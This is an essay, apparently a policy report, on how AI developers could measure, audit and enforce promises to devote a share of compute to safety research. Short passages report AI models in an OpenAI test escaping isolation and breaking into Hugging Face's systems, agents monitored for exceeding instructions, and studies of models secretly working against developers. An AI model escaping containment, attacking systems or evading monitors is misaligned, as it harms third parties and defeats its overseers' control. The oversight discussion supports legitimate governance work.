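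A percentage also leaves less room for argument about whether a company has kept its word. Once everyone has agreed on what the percentage is measured against and which work counts, checking it only requires dividing one number by another. Those definitions are hard to write, but a company can settle them in advance, before it is under pressure to release a model. Deciding whether a model's protections are adequate takes expert judgement, often under that pressure.

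Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a more general case for imperfect commitments. Understanding AI risk as well as the risks in mature industries could take decades, so he argues that companies should adopt early versions, find their flaws and keep revising them, as they do with their products. His examples are if-then commitments, but the argument applies equally well to compute. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour than on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

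A company that promises a share of its compute to safety research should publish its reasons for the number and a date for reviewing it. The review should look at whether safety teams used the chips they were offered, how many good projects they turned down for lack of compute, and whether the results held up on the newest models. With a year of such records, a company could defend its next number much better than anyone can defend 20 percent, 25 percent or a third today.

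## Which work counts as safety, and the figures developers have published

A developer can report a larger share of compute for safety without changing how it uses any of that compute, by counting more of its work as safety research. Suppose it uses 5 percent of its compute for research that everyone would call safety, and another 10 percent for training that makes its models both better behaved and more useful. Counting that training raises the safety share from 5 percent to 15 percent.

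Cases like this arise because safety research can also make models more capable, an effect called capability spillover. Sometimes the safer model is also a better one, as when a chatbot that has learned to admit ignorance misleads fewer people and is easier to sell. In other cases, a safety team's discovery helps colleagues train the next model. Even an auditor who could see every job on every chip would therefore need a rule for counting such work.

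### Five hard cases

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the most important case, because it can use a lot of compute. After its first training, a model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Further training teaches it to do what the user asks and to refuse some requests. This is alignment in the plainest sense, but it also turns the model into a product, so a developer with no interest in safety would do it anyway. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it.

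Interpretability research is hard to classify because its effect on capabilities may only appear later. Suppose a team uses 50,000 GPU-hours in July to study why a model gives false answers, and finds that it learned to guess from some of its training data. In October another team cleans the data based on this finding, and the next model is both more honest and better at mathematics. The July work looked like pure safety research at the time. If the company revised its old figures whenever a result turned out to help capabilities, no figure would be final. It is more practical to classify a project by what its researchers could reasonably expect at the start, and to count the later data cleaning and training as capabilities work.

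Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could do things such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. The test itself doesn't improve the model, but testers often have to give the model better tools and prompts to find out what it can do at its best, and these may then be useful elsewhere. Engineers can also turn the test tasks into training tasks. A test has little spillover if its tasks and results stay out of training. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log whether each inference job feeds into training, which would help to distinguish these tests from the others.

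Misuse filters are safeguard classifiers that screen customer traffic. Developing a better filter is research, but running an existing one on a billion messages isn't, even if it prevents more harm that year than the research does. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, filters have their own line and take 4 percent of compute, the same share as research with minimal capability spillover. A company that merged the two lines would appear to do twice as much safety research.

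Monitoring a company's own AI agents is harder to classify. It clearly serves a safety purpose, since the monitors look for agents that exceed their instructions or attack other systems. But if most of the agents do capabilities research, monitoring also lets the company run more of them. The compute it uses is then part of the compute used for that research, much as a factory's fire alarms are part of the cost of production. Dean and Larsen want the log to link every monitoring job to the work it monitors, so that an auditor could count the monitoring as part of that work.

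### Three rules for counting

The most generous rule counts any work with a safety purpose, which can cover all five cases above. It is easy to apply because nobody has to measure what the work achieved. But a manager who wants a higher share can easily abuse it by adding a sentence about reliability, perhaps a true one, to a project's description.

A company could instead count work only if it helps safety more than capability. This is probably closest to what people mean by safety research, and it allows mixed projects that do a lot of good. But safety and capability have no common unit. If a method halves how often a model deceives people and also raises its coding score by 3 points, experts could reasonably disagree about which effect is larger, and the company has an interest in the answer.

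Safety tests don't settle such disagreements. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of language models on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed that score. Results on many of the safety tests followed it closely. A company could therefore train a more capable model, get higher safety scores and describe the training as safety work.

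A fairer measure would count only improvement beyond what greater ability predicts. Suppose models of a certain ability usually score 70 on a truthfulness test. If a company's new model has that ability and scores 72 after special training, only about 2 points should be credited to the training, even if the company's previous model scored 60.

The strictest rule counts only work with minimal capability spillover. Nobody has to weigh safety against capability, because any sizeable gain in capability disqualifies the work, however much it helps safety. Dean and Larsen use a rule close to this one. They class compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", including when the same work improves safety, and they have a separate category for research whose effect on capabilities is minimal. Read literally, "any" would exclude nearly everything, since knowing how a model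 fails usually helps someone to improve it. In practice the rule depends on how much spillover still counts as minimal.

### One budget under all three rules

Consider an invented developer with 100 units of compute. Customers use 34 units, capabilities research uses 40, and 5 are idle. The other 21 go to work that the company describes as safety:

| Work | Compute | Any safety purpose | Helps safety more than capability | Minimal spillover |
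|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability that also improves training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests kept out of training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other interpretability and tests for deception | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running misuse filters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Share of all compute** | | **21%** | **14%** | **8%** |
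| **Research only, share of all compute** | | **13%** | **6%** | **4%** |
| **Research only, share of R&D compute** | | **25%** | **11%** | **8%** |

The last two rows leave out the filters and monitoring because running them is not research. The R&D compute in the last row is 53 units, with 40 for capabilities research and 13 for the first four kinds of work in the table.

The same company can truthfully report anything from 4 to 25 percent, depending on what it counts as safety. It would pass a 20 percent test if it counted everything with a safety purpose, but fall far short if it counted only research with minimal spillover. Whether it counts instruction training matters most, since leaving that out removes a third of the 21 percent figure and more than half of the 13 percent figure.

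Some entries are debatable. Instruction training arguably does help safety more than capability, and monitoring an agent arguably should count under the strict rule because it doesn't make any model more capable. Reclassifying either one changes the result by several points. None of the rules excludes work the company would have done without a pledge, so a company that already trains its models to follow instructions can meet part of a purpose-based promise without doing anything new.

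### A strict rule written for a cap

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would let a government or a group of companies slow AI progress. They think it should meet three conditions:

- Restricting the compute for capabilities activities must slow progress substantially.
- This must remain true when companies adjust or rename their work to avoid the restriction.
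- Reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a rule counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three conditions. They prefer a more complicated rule whose exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". This lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and it keeps models available to outsiders, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If these two exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both.

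A definition that works for a cap on capabilities research can work badly for a minimum safety share. Westover and Sheffield say it matters little how the rule classifies work that uses little compute. That is sensible for a cap, but safety research may itself use only a small share of the total. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute, and research with minimal spillover takes 4 percent. If a company misclassifies 3 percentage points of compute as safety instead of capabilities, the capabilities figure falls by less than 5 percent, while the safety figure rises by 75 percent.

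They would also rather class harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the cap. Under a cap, this mistake slows a company a little more than necessary, but under a safety minimum it encourages the company to drop valuable mixed research in favour of projects that are easier to classify but may teach it less. The automated researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 would have run into this problem, because Leike expected it to do some capabilities engineering too.

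Finally, work that doesn't advance capabilities isn't necessarily safety research. Adapting a model to fill in one customer's forms might qualify as narrow product development, but it shouldn't count towards a safety minimum. A pledge therefore needs its own definition of safety research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives an example of reporting that lists safety R&D separately from AI R&D and external inference (serving customers).

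A company could set its minimum using the strict rule, so that nobody can meet the minimum by relabeling ordinary training as safety work. It could report mixed research on a second line and the compute used to run filters and monitors on a third. The company would still have a reason to do mixed research, because outsiders would see it, and readers who prefer a broader definition could add the lines together.

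### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

Anthropic published the most detailed public figures from any developer on 17 September 2026, together with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. From 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

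According to Soni, Anthropic counted compute as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for this reason. This is close to the rule that work must help safety more than capability. Counting ties as capabilities work lowers the safety share. But a project that helps safety only slightly more than capability would presumably count entirely as safety, which raises the share compared with dividing the project's compute between the two. An outsider can't tell which effect is bigger without a list of the largest mixed projects.

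The sample also covers only a short period. A company will probably do more safety work in a week when it is testing a new model before release than in a week when it is busy with a large training run. Anthropic calls the figures a snapshot and expects them to change if developers coordinate to slow AI progress.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. If research took between half and three quarters of Anthropic's compute that week, safety work used about 3 to 4.5 percent of the total, comparable to the 5 percent Gan assumes as a starting point.

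Anthropic's figure is far below the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. However, they also counted work on misuse and bias, and Anthropic may have left some of that work out.

Six percent may still be a lot of compute in absolute terms. If half of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2023 is only about 21,000. Anthropic may have been using more compute for safety research in an ordinary week of 2026 than OpenAI had promised three years earlier. But models also became much larger in those three years, so many experiments needed more compute.

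### What the 12 percent measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which news reports explain in different ways:

| Account | What the 12 percent is |
|---|---|
| Soni, for Reuters | Safety's share of the compute for research carried out by AI itself |
| Infobae | Safety's share of the R&D compute directed by AI agents |
| Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* | Safety's share of the compute for "AI-led" R&D |
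| Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg | The top of a range for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research |
| EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* | AI-driven R&D's share of all AI R&D compute |

The evidence strongly favours the reading that Soni, Infobae and the Israeli business newspaper Globes all published within about a day of the announcement. Ghaffary also treats both numbers as safety shares, though "monitoring" is a poor name for work that includes interpretability, and the percentages refer to research compute, not all the company's computing resources. Only EconoTimes, which published its account five weeks later, treats the 12 percent as the size of the AI-driven work.

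On the better-supported reading, the 6 percent is an average. Safety's share of AI-led research was 12 percent, so its share of the remaining research must have been below 6 percent. If AI-led research used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety's share of the rest was about 4 percent. AI-led research can't have used much more than half, because that alone would have put the average above 6 percent.

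The higher share in AI-led research could mean that Anthropic's safety teams hand more of their work to agents than other teams do. It could also mean that people still lead the largest training runs, which add a lot of compute to the capabilities side of research that isn't AI-led.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. To judge mixed projects, they will need to see much confidential material. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of the pace of Anthropic's AI development, and the company redacted much of it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the exact causes of the speedup could show others how to go faster.

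The same secrecy makes it hard for a company to prove in public that a safety project did little to improve capabilities, since it would have to explain what does improve its models. McCandlish also promised a report from Anthropic on its safety practices and the speed of its progress, but did not say whether it would include new compute figures.

### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

On 18 August 2026, a month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered. OpenAI announced the system after models in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute.

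This overhead is a percentage of the monitored work alone, and counting it towards a research share would reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for monitoring. If it ran twice as many risky agents, it would use 12 units and its safety share would rise, although nobody had done any more research. If researchers found a way to monitor just as well with half the compute, the share would fall.

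Research produces methods that a company can reuse on later models, while monitoring has to continue for as long as the agents run. The two overlap, because designing a monitor is research and its records can show researchers how agents misbehave. At Anthropic, monitors screen every agent action before it happens, and in August they blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Infobae, a separate system checks records afterwards and marks one or two in every thousand for further analysis. Studying those marked records to understand why agents misbehave could reasonably count as safety research, while the routine screening is a running cost.

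A developer running thousands of agents may prevent more harm this year by monitoring them than by funding another experiment. But a safety share that includes monitoring is a poor measure of how much the company is learning, so developers need to report monitoring and research separately.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence have no well-known comparable figure, and no well-known promise to give safety research a fixed share of compute. One of them may have published a figure that attracted little attention. The lack of a well-known figure doesn't imply a low share, since a company may do a lot of safety research without measuring the compute it uses.

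Epoch AI has estimated the total compute of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If one of these companies published how many GPU-hours its safety teams used, and on which types of chip, anyone could work out roughly what share went to safety. Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence would also have to publish their total compute, because Epoch AI's estimates don't cover them.

Microsoft would have to choose especially carefully which total to use when calculating safety's share of its compute. It develops its own models, but it also rents chips to other companies and runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. Even if its safety teams had as many chips as Anthropic's, their share of all the compute in its data centres would be tiny compared with their share of the compute its own AI researchers use.

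Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever cofounded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, says that a safe superintelligence is its only goal and only product, and that it works on safety and capabilities together. The share of its compute that goes to safety could be close to 100 percent if any work with a safety purpose counts. But because the company is trying to build the most capable AI system ever made, the share could be very small under a definition that includes only safety work that does little to advance capabilities.

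## Counting and auditing the share

After a company decides which work counts as safety research, it must measure the compute that work uses and give outsiders a reason to believe the result. OpenAI never published such a measurement for its 2023 promise, so the debate about it depends on leaks and short official statements. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published the most concrete plan for producing measurements that outsiders could trust. They designed it to let companies show that they were slowing capabilities research, but the records it calls for would also show how much compute went to safety.

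### Earlier ideas

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors, described ways for AI developers to back up claims about their own conduct. It recommended that at least one AI lab measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, then report whether others could use the same methods. It also proposed audit trails and a task force to work out how to run and fund outside audits. Calculating a safety share requires measuring much more than one project, because a company that leaves some of its other work out of the total will report too high a percentage.

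*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explained why compute is a good place for governments to intervene in AI. Compared with data and algorithms, compute is easy to detect and measure, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies make the chips. This argument is mainly about hardware. A regulator could know that a company has a million chips without knowing what the company uses them for, so a log would have to record that use.

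### Logging every job

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database that accounts for all its compute. Every entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The rest depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who appears as the user | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
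| Customer inference | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An internal key | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the work it monitors |

The links between entries matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a safety researcher's agent launches 200 experiments overnight, an auditor should be able to trace all of them back to that researcher's project. The links could also help the auditor spot an agent that began on a safety project and drifted into improving the training code.

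Transcripts will be missing for users whose agreements bar the company from keeping their text. For their requests, the log can show how many tokens each one used but not what it was for. Dean and Larsen allow for such requests from inside the company as well as from customers, so an auditor would want to know how much internal work runs without transcripts, and why.

### From chip-hours to categories

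The proposal includes an invented extract from such a log. In it, one researcher has used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips to run a program called "train.py", and another has used 12,400 hours on them to run "evals.py". At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the two jobs come to 240,000 and 31,000 H100-equivalent hours. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion ratios they use.

The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. File names don't help much. The "evals.py" job in the extract looks like an evaluation, but its data is called "rl-envs-v2", which suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The job could be a safety test or part of training the next model, and a reviewer would have to find out how the results were used to tell which.

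Honest mistakes in classifying compute tend to inflate a small safety share. Suppose a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for safety research, and its classifier mislabels 3 percent of each as the other. The classifier will count 1.9 percentage points of capabilities work as safety, but only 0.1 points of safety work as capabilities. The company will then report a safety share of 5.8 percent, nearly one and a half times the true share. If the company instead used 20 percent for safety and 48 percent for capabilities, the same error rate would produce a reported share of 20.8 percent, which is close enough for most purposes.

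Finally, the company estimates its idle compute. This estimate needs checking because unlogged jobs can make busy chips look idle. Electricity readings would help, since a working chip draws far more power than an idle one. The company also has to say whether it counts idle chips in the total used to calculate the safety share. If 7 percent of compute is idle, a safety share of 4 percent of all compute is 4.3 percent of the compute in use.

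### The published breakdown

The next step is a regular public report, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate such a report with two invented breakdowns, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
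| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures add up to 100 percent only if output used in training is counted separately from the rest of customer service. The 1 percent in the right-hand column is the remainder after subtracting the other uses. Dean and Larsen count output used in training as capabilities compute because a company could otherwise label the production of training data as customer service.

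Non-capabilities R&D is the table's closest measure of the safety share, though it can include work unrelated to safety. At full speed it is 4 percent of all compute and 6 percent of R&D compute, which happens to match what Anthropic reported for a week in July. In the slowed-down company it is 11 percent of all compute and 37 percent of R&D compute. The share of R&D compute rises so steeply because the company has shrunk its capabilities research, so a promise based on R&D compute is easier to keep during a slowdown.

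Along with the breakdown, the company would publish its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen also want the company to describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. Reporting every two weeks would make it hard for the company to pick a flattering week, since readers could compare 26 reports a year. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the reports through a channel with penalties for false figures, and expect that chief executives and boards would then check their own numbers more carefully.

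### What 30 projects can reveal

The random choice is weighted by compute, so a project that used 100,000 GPU-hours is 100 times as likely to be picked as one that used 1,000. A company gains nothing by splitting a mislabelled training run into a hundred small jobs, because the chance of picking any one of them adds up to the chance of picking the whole run.

Suppose that a fraction f of the compute a company claims for safety is really something else, and that reviewers recognise every such case they see. Each draw misses the mislabelled work with probability 1 − f. All 30 draws miss it with probability (1 − f)^30, so the chance of catching at least one case is:

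chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − f)^30

The table gives this chance for several values of f. It also gives the chance if reviewers recognise only half the cases they see, and the chance over six reports with a fresh sample each time.

| Mislabelled fraction of safety compute | One report | One report, half the cases recognised | Six reports (12 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 84% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 97% |
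| 5% | 79% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | over 99.9% |

A single report will often miss a small amount of mislabelling, but a company that keeps doing it will probably be caught within a few months. The last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes reviewers always recognise mislabelling. A well-disguised project may fool the same reviewers every time they examine it.

If all 30 projects are genuine, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 9.5 percent of the claimed safety compute is mislabelled. For a company that reports a 20 percent share, the true share would then be at least 18.1 percent, provided the rest of the log is accurate. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would take 59 projects, and lowering it to 2 percent would take 149. If one project in 30 is bad, anything from about 0.1 to 17 percent of the compute could be mislabelled.

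These figures assume that the sample is drawn fairly and that the descriptions are detailed enough to judge the projects. The auditor should draw the sample, and only after the company has closed the log for that period, so that nobody can alter the entries for the chosen projects in advance. Reviewers also need to see code and results, because a company could hide an unrelated training run inside a large, genuine safety project and still give a short description that is mostly true.

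The sample is also limited because it comes only from research that the company has already put in the non-capabilities category. It can't include a cluster missing from the log or research that the company has booked as customer service, and more draws wouldn't change that.

### How a count goes wrong

Lifland says an auditor has to check both that the visible compute follows the claimed breakdown and that the company isn't using other compute out of view. The second check matters because even a perfect log of nine data centres is of limited use if the company is also using a tenth that the auditor can't see.

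Bills are a good check on the chips a company rents, because the cloud provider keeps its own records. If a provider charges for 500,000 chips over two weeks, the company's log should contain 168 million chip-hours, including idle ones. A log with only 158 million would be missing about 6 percent. A company that owns its data centres has no such bill, so the auditor would have to work from purchase records, electricity use and site visits.

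Work done outside the company is harder to trace. Lifland's examples include a developer using another company's models for its own AI research, and a developer's publicly released model doing research outside the company, with the results returning to the developer. The chips involved may all be visible and correctly logged as a company's customer inference.

Outside compute and mislabelled work are among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright. When a number becomes a target, people adjust their work to improve the number (Goodhart's law). Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to explicitly state that the company isn't doing capabilities research in either of these ways. They also mention two kinds of real deception: by executives, and by groups inside the company without its leaders' knowledge.

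Mislabelling capabilities research as safety work inflates a company's reported safety share far more than running the same amount of it on hidden chips. Suppose a company reports 100 units of compute, 20 of them for safety. If it runs another 6 units of capabilities research on hidden chips, its true safety share is 18.9 percent (20 out of 106). If 6 of the 20 safety units are really capabilities research, the true share is 14 percent. Under a cap on capabilities research, either method would let the company do the same 6 units of forbidden work. An auditor checking a safety minimum should therefore spend relatively more time reviewing projects, and relatively less looking for secret data centres, than one checking a cap.

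### An error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because limits on capabilities research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditor. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a real company.

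Their summary of this result doesn't specify what the error is a percentage of. The most natural base is all of a company's compute, since the proposal divides up the whole fleet and is meant to limit how much of it could go to capabilities research unnoticed. But the error could also be a percentage of capabilities compute, or of whatever figure the auditor is checking. It is unrelated to the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for safety research.

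The next table shows the lowest true safety share under each reading, if all the error is capabilities research mislabeled as safety research. The figures start from the full-speed example, and any extra safety compute comes out of capabilities research.

| Reported safety share of all compute | Error is 6% of all compute | Error is 6% of reported capabilities compute | Error is 6% of the reported safety figure |
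|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 4% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 14% | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 25% | 19% | 22.4% | 23.5% |
| 33% | 27% | 30.9% | 31.0% |

On the most natural reading, an audit could confirm that a company reporting 20 percent is doing a substantial amount of safety research, but not that it has reached 20 percent. To prove it had reached 20 percent, the company would have to report 26 percent. It would have to report 31 percent to prove it had met a minimum of 25 percent, and about 39 percent for a minimum of one third.

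Small shares are much harder to verify. Safety research at Anthropic probably used 3 to 4.5 percent of all compute in the published week, and an error of 6 percentage points could account for all of it. The figure could still be right, because the 6-point limit is for a company under pressure to cheat, and an honest company with careful records would presumably have a much smaller error. But an auditor who couldn't rule out cheating couldn't confirm the figure, or tell a 3 percent share from a 5 percent one.

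The reading in the last column would make an audit useful whatever the size of the safety share. But it is the least plausible reading for a small share, because the auditor would have to find nearly all the mislabelled work in a category that is tiny compared with capabilities research. In the full-speed example, 6 percent of the safety figure is 0.24 percent of the company's compute. A drafter who wants to rely on the estimate should settle the base first, then set the reporting threshold above the minimum by the size of the error.

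How much error to accept is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks. A compute promise could similarly end up excluding mixed projects if the parties can't agree on how to inspect them.

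Each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. The same article describes this trade-off for treaties between states, but it applies to company audits too. Special hardware might ease it by producing cryptographic evidence of how a chip was used without revealing the details of the training. Such tools aren't ready yet, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose author says he is not an expert. Even when they are ready, they could at best certify which program a chip ran, not whether the program was safety research.

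### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor needs to see more than the company's own summary, and until recently few outsiders could. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators, whose work would include checking that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators with employee-level access (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

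A month later Anthropic gave employee-level access to its models to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that also reviewed its pace of development. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees, and that METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access.

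OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table lists their tasks, taken from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the lengths given in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Company | Evaluator | Arrangement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with office space and internal tools | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
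| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers working at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

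None of these tasks is to count compute. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because it covers safety practices in general and the permitted redactions don't obviously include a compute share. But a compute audit would need every cluster's logs and the contracts with cloud providers, and a risk assessment team may not have access to them.

OpenAI's evaluators would find the job harder. The company says it can give them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her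 criticism and OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and says evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

The rules on publication matter as much as access. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms and concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators. In a compute audit, a researcher might tell the auditor that a project on the safety budget is really meant to improve coding. Unless the developer confirmed this, an auditor under Apollo's rules would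 have to find proof in the code or the logs before publishing it, and so would need the right to search them.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also falls short of full employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes this partly to the cost and difficulty of protecting a company's intellectual property. Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with the evaluators was under way, and had asked for legislation to make them compulsory.

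### A precedent from METR's review

METR has examined Anthropic's compute figures once, for its November 2026 report. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to data on training and compute, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This review was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Access to internal data therefore let reviewers answer a question about compute that outsiders could only have guessed at.

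Readers of the report can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than it would like. A compute audit should be easier to publish, because a percentage reveals much less than an explanation of why research is speeding up. The project descriptions would be sensitive, but an auditor could keep the most revealing ones confidential and still publish the overall result, the number of projects it read and the number it disputed.

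Outside reviewers also need money and compute. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. An auditor who runs AI classifiers over a company's logs every two weeks might depend on the company in the same way. Clients commonly pay for financial audits too, but this gives the company some influence over how thorough the work can be. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, which could add to the handful of organisations that now do this work. Lifland would like auditors to have government support as well.

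### What outsiders can work out on their own

Without access, outsiders can only roughly estimate a company's total compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 based on power figures, and 506,000 based on spending, which is about a third more. A rival estimated Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute that year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The top of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is 44 percent above its central estimate, so an outsider could not tell if a log left out 6 percent of the chips.

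Such estimates can still expose a claim that is far from the truth. Suppose SpaceXAI had said at the end of 2025 that its safety researchers had 200,000 H100-equivalents, and that this was 20 percent of its compute. Those figures would imply a total of one million. Epoch AI's range for the company ends at 700,000, so either the chip count or the percentage would have been wrong.

Adding up the GPU-hours reported in published safety papers gives a rough minimum for a company's safety compute. The true total may be far higher, because companies don't publish everything and papers often leave out failed runs. Counting safety staff is even less informative, because projects differ so much in the compute they need.

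Beyond that, outsiders depend on what people inside a company choose to tell them. Members of the Superalignment team could tell without checking any log that they were getting nowhere near 20 percent, and they could have been just as sure of a shortfall if their share had been 5 percent. But they probably couldn't have told 17 percent from 20, and neither could the journalists they spoke to.

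## Making a commitment binding

If an auditor finds that a developer promised safety research 20 percent of its compute but gave it 12 percent, the consequences depend on the form of the promise. The table lists the main forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form of promise | Who could enforce it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Almost nobody | Bad publicity, perhaps the loss of some staff |
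| Figure published regularly | Almost nobody, but critics have evidence | Bad publicity each time the figure falls short |
| Statement in an official filing | California's attorney general, or financial regulators and investors | Up to $1 million per violation in California, possibly far more under securities law |
| Contract or charter term | The other party, or shareholders | Damages, or a court order to provide the compute |
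| Legal minimum | A regulator, usually through the courts | Whatever the law sets, up to a halt in development |

### Pledges and published figures

The dispute over OpenAI's public promise in 2023 has brought the company bad publicity and questions from five senators, but no penalty. In principle, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

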